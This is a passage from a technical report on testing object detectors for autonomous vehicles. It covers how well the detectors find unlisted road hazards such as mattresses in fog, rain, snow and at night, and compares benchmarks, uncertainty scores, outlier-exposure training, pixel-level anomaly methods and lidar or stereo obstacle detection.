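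Recall should be reported with the number of false alarms at each severity, because a detector that marked half of every foggy image "unknown" would find nearly all the mattresses but raise too many false alarms to be useful on the road.

### Intervals over scenes

Frames from the same scene are not independent tests, because a detector that finds a tyre in one frame will probably find it in the next. For example, a detector might have a recall of 40% on 20 scenes of 100 frames, with one hazard per scene. Treating the 2,000 frames as independent gives a 95% interval of about 38% to 42%. If the correlation between frames in a scene is 0.5, the 2,000 frames carry about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval is roughly 25% to 55%.

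The tester can calculate the interval by resampling whole scenes. The tester draws 20 scenes at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all the frames of each in both the clear and the foggy version. The tester then recalculates the four recalls and the difference between the two losses. After repeating this a few thousand times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the results for each figure as its interval.

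Showing that degradation lowers recall more for unlisted objects than for familiar ones takes many scenes. Suppose the example above came from 200 scenes, each with one familiar object and one unlisted hazard. In fog, the detector misses 44 hazards that it found in clear air and finds 4 that it had missed, a net loss of 20 points. For familiar objects, the counts are 33 and 3, a net loss of 15 points. The extra loss for hazards is 5 points, but if the two kinds of object vary independently, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 13. At the same rates, the tester would need around 550 scenes to rule out zero. A smaller test can still show that recall in fog is too low, which is the more important result.

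### Foggy Lost and Found

The study by Schmidt and colleagues comes closest to this design. They added synthetic fog at three densities to Lost and Found, a dataset of small road hazards, and kept the original labels. They then tested U3HS, a convolutional network, and Prior2Former, a transformer. Both are segmentation models built to find unknown objects.

For every pixel, each model outputs one positive number per class, which is larger when there is more evidence for that class. The uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the sum of these numbers. With 19 classes, a sum of 190 gives an uncertainty of 0.1, and a sum of 19 gives 1. High uncertainty marks a pixel as possibly part of an unknown object.

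The experiment also included the whole-image score from the first section as a fog monitor. The score uses a Gaussian mixture model (a sum of bell curves) to estimate how common an image's U3HS features are among the clear training images.

| | No fog | Visibility 600 m (β = 0.005) | 300 m (β = 0.01) | 150 m (β = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3HS, AP | 55.8 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 50.1 |
| U3HS, FPR95 | 26.1% | 45.4% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
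| Prior2Former, AP | 66.6 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Prior2Former, FPR95 | 16.8% | 16.0% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| Fog monitor, FPR95 | – | 92.3% | 84.6% | 47.8% |
| Fog monitor, AUROC | – | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The first four rows give pixel-level results. For U3HS, the lightest fog raised FPR95 the most, from 26% in clear air to 45%. This means the model would have to flag 45% of the ordinary pixels to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. FPR95 was slightly better in thicker fog, so testing only the thickest fog would have underestimated the harm.

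Prior2Former barely changed, and its AP rose by three points. Fog may hide distant background that would otherwise cause false alarms, but the experiment does not test this. The results have no confidence intervals, so changes of a point or two may be noise. The comparison covers only two models, which differ in many ways, so it is weak evidence that transformers in general perform better in fog.

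As with AP for box detectors, these scores can stay steady in fog even when a model misses objects. Computing FPR95 means choosing a new threshold at each fog density so that 95% of obstacle pixels are flagged, whereas a vehicle might keep the threshold set in clear weather. Prior2Former's results therefore show only that it still ranks obstacle pixels above ordinary ones in fog, not how many obstacles it would find on the road.

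### Fog that the monitor misses

In the lightest fog, the monitor was nearly useless. To detect 95% of the foggy images, it would also have to flag 92% of the clear ones. (Under the reversed definition of FPR95, it would miss 92% of the foggy images.) Yet U3HS, whose features the monitor uses, had its highest FPR95 on obstacles in this fog.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that fog the monitor misses matters less because it does little harm to the models. They base this on Foggy Cityscapes, where they compared the monitor's results with the models' accuracy on familiar classes, measured by mean IoU (the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes).

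| Visibility | Monitor, FPR95 | U3HS, mean IoU | Prior2Former, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 84% | 58.8 | 75.8 |
| 300 m | 45% | 56.2 | 73.6 |
| 150 m | 7% | 51.9 | 68.5 |

The results give the paper's claim limited support. As fog thickens, accuracy falls and the monitor improves. The paper reports correlations above 0.9 between the two, but three fog densities are very few for a correlation. The comparison also omits clear weather, so it does not show how much the lightest fog reduces accuracy.

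The bigger problem is that mean IoU covers only familiar classes. On Lost and Found, fog of the same density raised U3HS's FPR95 on obstacles by 19 points. Light fog may therefore do little harm to the segmentation of roads and cars while making it much harder to separate obstacles from their surroundings. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model, whose AP fell by only four points, and the other model was unharmed. But it is enough to reject the argument that a system must handle unlisted objects safely whenever a fog monitor raises no alarm. An assessor should ask for recall on unlisted hazards in the images that the monitor accepts as normal.

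The monitor looks much better on some other datasets. Its FPR95 was 0.3% on ACDC's bad-weather images and 4.5% on a rainy version of Cityscapes. But it was also 0.6% on A2D2, which Schmidt and colleagues included to represent a small change of dataset rather than bad weather. The monitor may therefore distinguish ACDC images largely by their different camera and streets. On Foggy Cityscapes, where only the fog changes, its FPR95 was 64% across all fog densities combined.

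Averaging the models' pixel uncertainties over the image worked even worse. For U3HS on ACDC, the AUROC was 0.30, below the 0.50 expected from guessing, which means the average uncertainty was usually lower for bad-weather images than for clear ones. Low average uncertainty therefore doesn't prove that conditions are normal.

Schmidt and colleagues also covered part of the image with white pixels to imitate a sensor fault. The monitor could not reliably detect patches smaller than about 0.7% of the image. For comparison, a mattress 25 metres away covers only about 0.1% of a two-megapixel image.

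### Real obstacles in five conditions

Tests with synthetic fog don't show how models handle obstacles in real bad weather. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) provides recordings of real obstacles from six cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The dataset has 12,661 lidar frames from 52 sequences in clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time conditions, but none in fog. The obstacles include cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders, backpacks, shopping carts and wooden boards. The team placed some of them and came across others during ordinary driving.

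An object is an outlier if it belongs to none of the 19 scored classes and lies on or right next to a drivable surface, which includes parking areas and the kerb. Permanent objects away from the road, such as benches and bus shelters, are not scored. A bin is therefore an outlier at the kerb but is not scored on the far side of the pavement. This rule suits a safety test because it counts the objects a vehicle might hit.

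Yan and colleagues also set the threshold properly. For each method, they find the threshold that flags 95% of the outlier points in a validation set, then apply it unchanged to a test set from other locations. The models label lidar points, some with the help of a front camera image. The best, LIDO, had an AUROC of 0.92 and an FPR95 of 33%. But at the fixed threshold, the IoU between the points it flagged and the true outlier points was only 1.07%, which means roughly 90 wrongly flagged points for every correct one. A model with a good AUROC can still produce output that no planner could use, because outlier points are so rare, about 300 per frame, that even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

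Adding camera images did not reliably improve outlier detection. When Yan and colleagues added them to a lidar model called Mask4Former3D, accuracy on familiar classes rose by 13.5 points in ordinary scenes, but the AUROC for outliers fell under all five scoring methods they tried. The effect was mixed with a second model.

The published results pool the five conditions, so they do not show what rain, snow or darkness does to the detection of obstacles. The pooled test is also mostly a clear-weather test:

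| Condition | Test sequences | Test frames | Share of outlier points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8 | 1,766 | 77% |
| Night | 2 | 357 | 4% |
| Cloudy | 2 | 666 | 6% |
| Rain | 2 | 618 | 6% |
| Snow | 2 | 352 | 8% |

Missing every obstacle at night would lower a method's overall recall by less than four percentage points. Recall could easily be calculated separately for each condition, but it would be hard to interpret because two sequences are too few for a useful confidence interval across scenes. Even if a method found 45% of the obstacles in one snowy sequence and 55% in the other, the standard 95% confidence interval for its recall in snow would stretch from below 0% to above 100%.

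The models were also trained on bad weather, since the training sequences include all five conditions and Yan and colleagues added a second dataset recorded in rain. DriveOSS therefore tests the detection of new obstacles in weather included in the training data. That is a fair test for a vehicle whose developer has trained for rain, but a poor guide to performance in weather missing from the training data.

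### Missed obstacles and false alarms

Training a model to handle new conditions can make it worse at flagging unknown objects, and vice versa. In *Generalize or Detect?* (2024), Gao, Li and colleagues compared two established kinds of training for segmentation models. The first kind prepares a model for new conditions, for instance by randomly changing the style of the training images. Models trained this way often failed to flag unknown objects, and some did worse at this than models without the extra training. The second kind teaches a model to flag unknown objects, but it made models far too uncertain about familiar objects in new conditions.

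Combining the two did not fully solve the problem. The first kind of training mostly changes the whole image, so the combined models handled weather but flagged familiar objects that looked unusual, such as cars in odd colours or pedestrians in unfamiliar clothes. A developer who reports only cars in fog, or only mattresses in clear air, could miss these errors. An assessor should therefore ask for new results in all four cells after any change to the training.

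Gao and colleagues address this by training on both changes at once. They paste the outline of a new object into the label map of a training scene, then have an image generator redraw the whole scene using a text prompt that sets the place, time and weather. They train the model to assign higher uncertainty to unknown objects than to familiar ones in both the original and the new image, while keeping the uncertainty of familiar objects similar in the two. They report the best results at the time on several test sets that contain both kinds of change. These results are for classifying pixels, so a detector that draws boxes would need to be tested separately.

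Several other studies of pixel methods found that changed conditions cause false alarms. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) reports that methods based on the statistics of Cityscapes usually performed worse on other data, especially on varied road surfaces. *ATTA* (2023) describes earlier methods that often mistook changes in weather, light or camera for unusual objects. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025), all the methods shown produced many false alarms on Indian roads after training on German ones, and even more at night. That last observation comes from looking at example images, so it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate.

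Snow can cause both kinds of error. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) presents 105 frames of obstacles in daylight and 55 taken during snowfall. Snowflakes in the air could trigger false alarms, and a water drop on the lens could cover part of the scene. Nearly all the comparison methods failed in the snow, while the paper's own method still performed reasonably well. Two of that method's features, added noise and a blurred input image, lowered its performance in snow but not in daylight. Settings tuned on clear images may therefore be wrong for bad weather. The 55 snow frames come from a single snowfall, so they cannot represent winter driving.

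### Text-prompted segmentation across weather

A text-prompted segmentation model can have "mattress" on its class list without any labelled mattresses in its road training data. These models rely on matching each part of an image to the class names. In *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation*, Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that the matches become noisier as images move further from the training conditions. In their examples, the word "sky" started to match parts of the image that were not sky. An existing model, CAT-Seg, then spread these errors to neighbouring pixels while refining the matches.

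For CAT-Seg, the kind of training images mattered more than the number of classes. Its mean IoU on three road datasets was 31.6 after training on 118,000 everyday photos with 171 classes, and 49.3 after training on about 3,000 Cityscapes street images with only seven classes.

To test unusual objects in bad weather, Zhao and colleagues used an image generator to paint deer, chairs, barrels and other objects into real ACDC photos. They discarded distorted results by hand and kept 1,000 images. The resulting set, ACDC-41, has ACDC's 19 classes and 22 new ones. Models scored higher on it than on ACDC with the usual 19 classes:

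| Model (larger backbone, trained on seven classes) | ACDC, 19 classes | ACDC-41 |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Seg | 48.5 | 59.2 |
| S²-Corr, the new method | 54.3 | 62.0 |

The average score does not establish that unusual objects are easy to find in bad weather. The painted objects may be larger or clearer than real ones, or lack the haze and darkness of the scene around them. The two sets also contain different images. The average combines familiar and unlisted objects, and because the models were trained on only seven classes, even "bus" and "truck" are new to them. The scores for individual classes, which Zhao and colleagues also publish, are a better guide for an assessor.

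Testers cannot use ACDC-41 to measure how much the weather itself worsens detection, because the painted objects have no clear-weather versions. To measure this, they could also paint the same objects into ACDC's paired clear photos.

### How little is known about box detectors

*On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems*, a conference paper from Johannes Kepler University Linz, tests out-of-distribution detection methods on images degraded by ageing sensors, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur. The paper's summary (2024) reports that every method tested had weaknesses and that performance changed notably when single pixels were altered. The summary gives no figures and does not specify whether the methods score boxes, pixels or whole images. The single-pixel result is a good reason to include dead pixels in a test, but it cannot be used to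 predict how many hazards a detector will miss.

*A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* alters images with three weather effects and four adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes meant to fool a model, and counts a method as correct when it flags an altered image as unusual. In the four-cell test, by contrast, a detector that marks a car "unknown" because of fog has made a mistake. A good score on the unified benchmark is therefore not evidence that a detector finds unlisted objects in fog.

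The main tests compare as follows:

| Test | What it scores | Unlisted objects | Degradation | Same scenes in clear images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Lost and Found, Schmidt and colleagues | Pixels, and whole images for the monitor | Real | Synthetic fog | Yes |
| DriveOSS, Yan and colleagues | Lidar points | Real | Real night, cloud, rain and snow | No |
| ACDC-41, Zhao and colleagues | Pixels | Painted in | Real fog, rain, snow and night | No |
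| Snowfall frames, *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* | Pixels | Real | Real snow | No |

None of these studies evaluates bounding boxes. Mahin and colleagues tested box detectors in actual bad weather, but only on four familiar classes. There appears to be no published study that tests a box detector on both familiar and unlisted objects in clear and degraded versions of the same road scenes, although one may exist.

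Results for pixels and lidar points are a weak substitute for tests of box detectors. A segmentation model scores every pixel, so there is always a score to compare with a threshold, even on an object the model does not recognise. A box detector may produce no candidate box for a mattress in fog, and pixel tests cannot measure how often that happens. When Montoya and colleagues tested box detectors on clear images, the most common result for unlisted objects was that the detector produced no candidate box.

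Testers could start to fill this gap with existing data. CODA has boxes around unlisted objects, and about 60 of its images show rain and 135 were taken at night. Those are enough for a first look, but there are no clear images of the same scenes for comparison. A tester could create a paired test by adding fog to CODA's clear images, using its lidar data to estimate distances. Testers could use DriveOSS for a test in real weather if someone grouped its outlier points into objects and projected them onto the camera images to make boxes. People would have to check those boxes, especially for small objects with few lidar points. DriveOSS also has only two sequences for each kind of bad weather, which is too few for a reliable recall figure.

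## Adding an output for unknown objects

A detector with a fixed class list has no output for "unknown", so the developer has to add one. The easiest way is to score the boxes the detector already produces and relabel the suspicious ones as unknown. The developer can also retrain the detector on images of unusual objects, run a second network that marks unusual pixels, or use lidar or stereo cameras to find anything that sticks up from the road. These options take more work, but most of them can find objects that the original detector never boxed, such as a mattress.

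### Scoring existing boxes

For each box, the network produces one raw number per class, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), in *From Pixel to Mask*, describe three common ways to turn them into a score for unknown objects. If z_c is the logit for class c:

- Maximum class probability is the largest value of exp(z_c) ÷ sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j.
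- Maximum logit is the largest z_c.
- Energy is −T × log(sum of exp(z_c ÷ T) over all classes c), where T is a constant, set to 1 below.

A low probability, a low maximum logit or a high energy suggests an unknown object. Here are three invented boxes from a detector with three classes:

| What is in the box | Logits (car, truck, bus) | Maximum probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
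| Car | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 8 | −8.0 |
| Truck that looks like a bus | 1, 7, 6.8 | 0.55 | 7 | −7.6 |
| Mattress | 3, 1, 0.5 | 0.82 | 3 | −3.2 |

Maximum probability ranks the truck as more likely to be unknown than the mattress, because the detector splits the truck's probability between "truck" and "bus". Energy and maximum logit avoid this problem. With an energy threshold of −5, the system marks only the mattress "unknown". But if the detector gives the mattress the same logits as the car, all three scores are the same for both objects, and the system accepts the mattress as a car.

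These scores need no retraining and almost no computing time. They also work when another company supplies the detector, as long as the logits are available. Methods that compare the network's internal features with those of familiar objects need access to those features and to the training data.

These scores are computed only for boxes the detector has drawn, so they cannot recover an object that has no box. In tests by Montoya and colleagues, the methods correctly marked an average of about 14% of the unknown objects that resembled familiar ones. In the everyday photos least like road scenes, methods based on class outputs found about 3% of the unknown objects, and methods based on internal features found about 9%.

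VOS improves the score itself by changing how a Faster R-CNN is trained. It fits a bell curve to the features of each familiar class and draws artificial outliers from the tails of those curves. The detector then learns to separate these outliers from familiar boxes. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that VOS was not meant to find boxes for unknown objects, but reports that it produced 25% more of these boxes than an ordinary Faster R-CNN. This increase is relative, so if the ordinary detector boxed 8 unknown objects in 100, VOS would box 10.

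Even when every object gets a score, the scores can be poor at distinguishing unknown objects. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) lists results for models that score every pixel. On 100 images from Fishyscapes Lost and Found, catching 95% of the obstacle pixels also flagged 46% of the ordinary pixels with maximum class probability and 38% with maximum logit.

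In bad weather, a fixed threshold may flag many familiar objects as unknown. Suppose fog multiplies the car's logits by 0.6, to 4.8, 1.2 and 0.6. Its energy rises to −4.8, just above the threshold of −5, so the system marks the car "unknown". The fog tests in the previous section scored pixels, not boxes, so they do not measure how often this happens to boxes. Parts of familiar objects can also be marked unknown. *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026) criticises earlier energy methods for this and for confusing unknown objects with background.

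### Training on inserted objects

Outlier exposure trains a model on examples that stand in for unknown objects. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, use it to teach a detector to put boxes on strange objects and label them "unknown". Their method, SynOE-OD, works as follows:

1. They ask ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street scene and get 90 classes, mostly household items, animals and other loose objects.
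2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, paints these objects into real street photos. It either replaces a familiar object, such as a car, or fills an empty patch of road.
3. A text-prompted detector, Grounding DINO, checks each painted area and draws a tighter box around the new object.
4. If the generator has painted another car where a penguin should be, they restore the original photo and the "car" label. If the check finds no object at all, they delete the box.
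5. They add one "unknown" class to an existing detector and fine-tune it on the familiar and painted objects together.

The main training set has 10,702 images from nuImages, a collection of driving photos. These images contain 82,197 familiar objects and 15,604 painted ones. The detector runs without an additional network.

Step 4 matters because the detector would otherwise have learned from wrong labels to call some cars "unknown". The check found 1,307 painted areas where one car had replaced another. Correcting their labels raised the detector's AP for cars from 51.0 to 54.7.

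Ilyas and colleagues used photographs of real obstacles to compare SynOE-OD with VOS and with a detector trained only on the familiar classes. They counted every box from this last detector as "unknown", whatever its label. Each cell in the table gives the number of objects found, followed by the number of false boxes.

| Detector | RoadObstacle21 (557 objects) | RoadAnomaly21 (731 objects) | Lost and Found (1,928 objects) |
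|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes only | 142 found, 144 false | 445 found, 6,772 false | 553 found, 3,932 false |
| VOS | 16 found, 17 false | 291 found, 2,359 false | 334 found, 921 false |
| SynOE-OD | 474 found, 471 false | 419 found, 1,222 false | 1,245 found, 2,565 false |

SynOE-OD found 85% of the objects in RoadObstacle21, compared with 25% for the detector trained only on familiar classes. This is strong evidence that training can recover objects that would otherwise get no box. On RoadAnomaly21, SynOE-OD found slightly fewer objects than the familiar-class detector, but it produced far fewer false boxes. One likely reason for the lower count is that RoadAnomaly21 includes flocks of sheep, while the training images contain at most three painted objects each.

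About half of SynOE-OD's boxes on RoadObstacle21 were false, or more than one per image. A vehicle could not brake for all of them. A higher confidence threshold would remove some of the false boxes, but also some of the 474 correct ones.

On the OoDIS benchmark, the best versions of SynOE-OD reached an AP of 57.6 on RoadObstacle21, 29.4 on RoadAnomaly21 and 39.2 on Fishyscapes. The previous best, a text-prompted detector, scored 48.5, 22.7 and 22.7. The new RoadObstacle21 score came from a detector with fixed classes, and the other two new scores came from a text-prompted detector after the same training.

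### What the new class costs

Adding the "unknown" class lowered the average AP on familiar classes from 40.8 to 38.8. AP fell by 1.2 points for cars and 0.9 for pedestrians, but by 3.5 for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers. The drop was largest for rare classes when the generator had painted over some of their few examples. Buses were also rare, but the generator did not paint over them, and their AP fell by only 0.7 points. A developer could therefore reduce the loss by painting new objects only on empty road or over common objects such as cars.

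Using fewer painted objects also helps. With a quarter of the altered images, the score on familiar classes fell by 0.4 points, compared with 1.7 for the full set. AP on RoadObstacle21 was still 46.4, compared with 48.7 for the full set and 12.0 for none.

None of these results shows how the method performs in a particular kind of weather. RoadObstacle21 includes some images taken at night and in bad weather, but the scores pool all conditions. Adding an "unknown" class also makes a new error possible in fog, because the detector may give that label to a faint car. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem in segmentation models (see the previous section). An assessor should therefore check how many familiar objects the detector labels "unknown" at each fog density, as well as how many hazards it finds.

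### Training a detector to suppress boxes

Wu and colleagues, who audited the labels of a widely used benchmark, also fine-tune detectors on artificial outliers, but with the opposite aim. They choose outliers that resemble familiar objects and train the detector to lower its objectness score for them, so that an object previously mislabeled "car" gets no box. This reduced such false labels by 91% for a YOLO detector on BDD100K. An earlier version, described in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), combined fine-tuning with a filter that checks the remaining boxes and reduced these false labels by 88%.

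Fine-tuning a detector to reduce false labels can make road hazards more dangerous. Suppose a detector labels 30 of 100 hazards as familiar objects and misses the other 70. Reducing the false labels by 91% leaves about 3 hazards with a box and 97 with none. The planner would have slowed down for some of the 30 before the fine-tuning, but afterwards it receives no warning about most of them.

The method is still useful when another component looks for obstacles. The detector then gives fewer wrong labels and false alarms, such as labeling a roadside statue a "person", while lidar or a second network finds obstacles such as a mattress. An assessor should ask what share of hazards get any bounding box before and after the fine-tuning, because a 91% drop in false labels doesn't measure how many hazards the whole system reports.

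Because the outliers resemble familiar objects, the detector might also start to miss real cars and people when fog makes them look less typical. The 91% figure does not measure this, so it would need a separate check.

### Does the detector learn "unknown" or a list of objects?

Training on chosen outliers teaches a model to separate objects in the known classes from those outliers. An object unlike either group can fall on either side of the boundary between them. If every training outlier is an animal or a piece of furniture, the detector may not learn to draw a box around a coil of cable.

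Ilyas and colleagues tested this with their list of 90 classes, 20 of which appear in the test sets. They removed those 20 and retrained the detector. For comparison, they removed 20 classes that do not appear in the test sets, such as printers and vacuum cleaners. The table shows AP on Lost and Found for two of the detectors.

| Training list | Fixed-class detector | Text-prompted detector |
|---|---|---|
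| All 90 classes | 32.0 | 29.2 |
| Without 20 classes that appear in the tests | 30.5 | 25.6 |
| Without 20 classes that do not appear in the tests | 31.5 | 25.1 |

Removing the classes that appear in the tests from the list hurt performance about as much as removing unrelated ones. The detectors therefore learned something that carries over to objects outside the list, and the variety of the classes seems to matter more than exactly which ones are included.

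Several problems weaken the evidence. The paper gives an AP on Lost and Found of 29.8 in one table and 32.0 in another for what seems to be the same fixed-class detector and training set. This 2.2-point difference is larger than the 1.5-point loss. Removing individual names also leaves similar objects in the training data, so a detector trained without sheep can still learn from other animals. The fixed-class detector had already been trained on COCO, which includes many animals and household objects, before it was trained on any painted ones.

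*Dream-Box* (2025) trains only the first stage of a Faster R-CNN on generated outliers, so that it learns to propose boxes for them. It trains the second stage only on known objects, then uses an energy score to identify which boxes are unknown. The classifier therefore doesn't learn a fixed appearance for unknown objects, but the method keeps the weaknesses of the energy score. The results on real obstacles suggest that an "unknown" class can also work.

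A more demanding test would remove a whole group, such as all animals, from the training list and measure recall on real animals. The private photographs of odd objects described in the section on clear images would test the same ability without retraining. Until a detector passes one of these tests, an assessor should treat "unknown" as a class that covers objects somewhat like the outliers used in training.

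### Marking unusual pixels

A second network can leave the detector alone and score every pixel of the image, including those of a mattress without a box. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this with a ratio. If x is the list of features that a network calculates for a pixel:

LR(x) = p_unknown(x) ÷ p_familiar(x)

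The top is how common such features are on unknown objects, and the bottom is how common they are on familiar ones. Nobody knows either distribution, but a classifier can estimate the ratio directly. If it trains on equal numbers of pixels from both groups, Bayes' rule gives P(unknown | x) = p_unknown(x) ÷ (p_unknown(x) + p_familiar(x)). Rearranging this gives:

LR(x) = P(unknown | x) ÷ (1 − P(unknown | x))

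A probability of 0.8, for example, gives a ratio of 4. The training outliers are objects cut out of COCO photos and pasted into Cityscapes street scenes, so p_unknown reflects how likely a pasted COCO object is.

An ordinary classifier can be very confident about pixels unlike anything in its training data. To reduce this, Hölle and colleagues make the network output an amount of evidence for each side, e_unknown and e_familiar. The ratio becomes (e_unknown + 1) ÷ (e_familiar + 1), and the uncertainty is 2 ÷ (e_unknown + e_familiar + 2). Three invented pixels show the effect:

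| Pixel | Evidence for unknown | Evidence for familiar | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary asphalt | 0.1 | 49 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Object similar to the pasted ones | 19 | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Object unlike anything in training | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.77 |

The last pixel has little evidence either way, so its ratio stays close to 1. A threshold of 0.5 flags it, while a threshold of 5 misses it. Whether the system reports the strangest objects therefore depends on the threshold.

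On five test sets, the method averaged an AP of 90.9 and an FPR95 of 2.5%, compared with 87.4 and 4.4% for an ordinary classifier with the same features. The gain was largest on a version of Lost and Found, where FPR95 fell from 6.6% to 1.2%. The boxes and pallets in that set differ from the pasted COCO objects, so this is good evidence that modelling the uncertainty helps with new kinds of obstacle.

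The claim that 2.5% is the lowest average among current methods is less certain, because most competitors have results for only some of the sets. On the four sets where the paper gives figures for both, a competitor called UNO averages 2.4% and the new method 2.8%, though UNO trained on more data. The paper's printed average for UNO, 3.5%, does not match the individual figures it lists for UNO.

The main network stays unchanged, so accuracy on familiar classes does not fall. The small classifier adds little computing time if the vehicle already runs the large network that produces the features. Otherwise, the developer has to add that network too.

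### Networks trained only on normal roads

A developer can also avoid choosing outliers by using a network that learns only what normal scenes look like and flags anything that differs. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such methods, most of which come from factory inspection, on AnoVox, a set of computer-generated road scenes. The benchmark uses 1,850 frames from 10 scenes, and about 15% of the frames contain an anomaly. The table shows some of the results.

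| Method and network | AUROC for whole frames | AP for pixels | Memory | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, DeiT-Small | 0.99 | 0.02 | 105 MB | 35 ms |
| PaDiM, WideResNet | 0.98 | 0.28 | 3,900 MB | 24,000 ms |
| CFA, WideResNet | 0.96 | 0.68 | 148 MB | 195 ms |
| Dinomaly, DeiT-Small | 1.00 | 0.66 | 149 MB | 45 ms |
| Tiny-Dinomaly, DeiT-Tiny | 0.99 | 0.66 | 38 MB | 19 ms |

PatchCore almost always identified which frames contained an anomaly but could barely locate it within the frame. It compares image patches with stored normal patches and ignores their position. A planner cannot steer around an anomaly without its location, so an assessor should look at the pixel-level results.

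Tiny-Dinomaly located anomalies as well as the larger version and could process about 50 frames per second on a desktop-class Intel processor. Genilotti and colleagues used the processor to stand in for a vehicle's computer, so the developer would have to measure the speed again on the actual vehicle hardware. The method often missed small or distant objects, and its maps became unreliable on bends.

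These results are encouraging, but they do not show how well the network would work on real roads, because the scenes are artificial. There are also only ten scenes, so an assessor should check that none supplied both training and test frames. A network that flags anything unusual may also flag fog, wet asphalt or a new kind of road surface, and the benchmark does not measure this.

### Turning pixels into objects

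The planner needs the position and size of each obstacle, so the developer has to convert the pixel map into separate objects. The simplest way is to apply a threshold, join neighbouring flagged pixels into patches, discard very small patches and draw a box around each remaining one.

Any of these steps can make the system miss a hazard. At 50 metres, the mattress from the earlier example is about 56 by 8 pixels. The network that Hölle and colleagues use calculates one set of features for each square of 14 by 14 pixels. Unless the developer enlarges the image first, the mattress is only four squares wide and less than one high. A rule that discards patches smaller than 500 pixels would remove it.

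The map may also break an object into pieces. Hölle and colleagues report that their maps are more fragmented than those from methods that classify whole regions, and that they mark tyres and parts of trailers incompletely because Cityscapes vehicles have them too. Suppose the map marks three patches on a mattress, and each patch's box covers a third of the mattress's box. Each patch's box has an IoU of 0.33, so at a threshold of 0.50 the mattress counts as missed and the patches count as three false alarms.

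Low pixel error rates can still mean many false objects. On the obstacle set where the method did best, its FPR95 was 0.19%. If the road fills a third of a two-megapixel image, the method would wrongly flag about 1,300 pixels, three times the area of the mattress at 50 metres. Those pixels could form one large patch or dozens of small ones, so an assessor should ask for the number of false objects per image after the conversion.

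Yan and Elger make the conversion easier by looking for gaps in the area that a segmentation model labels as road. They fill in the area's outline and treat every gap inside it as a possible obstacle. The image-and-text model CLIP then compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 familiar classes and discards it if any class scores above 0.8. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, this lowered FPR95 to 11%, from 36% for the method it builds on, without retraining.

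The method can only detect a hazard that leaves a gap. If the segmentation model labels the mattress "road", CLIP has nothing to check. CLIP can also discard a real hazard that looks like a familiar object. In snow or rain, white patches and puddles may create gaps that are not obstacles, but the test results are not broken down by weather.

There is more evidence on degraded images for pixel methods than for box methods, and it is mixed. *ClimaOoD* (2025) reports that all four methods it tested on artificially generated scenes did worse in bad weather. One method's AUROC fell only from 98.1 to 97.8 on city streets, while the largest losses, in tunnels and at night, were 3 to 5 points of AP. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) covers conditions including fog, sandstorms and blizzards, and reports a large decline for Mask2Anomaly, a leading method. On Foggy Lost and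 Found, one model produced many more false alarms in light fog, while another barely changed. A developer therefore cannot use weather results for one pixel method to support another.

### Finding obstacles from their shape

Software can use lidar or stereo cameras to detect a mattress without classifying it. With lidar, it estimates the road surface, removes the points on it and groups the rest into objects. CODA used this method. Anything in the vehicle's path that rises more than, say, 15 centimetres above the road counts as an obstacle.

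A stereo system compares images from two cameras mounted side by side. A point at distance d shifts between the images by f × B ÷ d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. If the cameras are H metres above the road, the top of an object h metres high shifts more than the road visible at the same height in the image. The extra shift is:

f × B × h ÷ (d × H) pixels

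The table assumes cameras 0.3 metres apart and 1.5 metres above the road, with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, and a mattress 0.2 metres high. It also shows how many lidar lines, spaced 0.2 degrees apart, hit the side of the mattress. The last three rows give the share of a laser pulse that remains after travelling through fog and back, which is exp(−2βd), assuming that fog weakens the laser about as much as visible light.

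| | 25 m | 50 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo, extra shift | 3.2 pixels | 1.6 pixels | 0.8 pixels |
| Lidar lines on the mattress | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Light that returns, visibility 600 m | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| Light that returns, visibility 150 m | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| Light that returns, visibility 50 m | 5% | 0.2% | 0.0006% |

Both systems have trouble with low objects at a distance. At 100 metres, on average less than one lidar line falls on the mattress, so the lidar would miss it in many scans. A plank 5 centimetres high produces an extra shift of only 0.4 pixels at 50 metres, which a stereo system could easily mistake for noise. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also names sparse and incomplete scans as a central difficulty in recognising unknown objects. Detecting an open manhole requires a separate check for holes.

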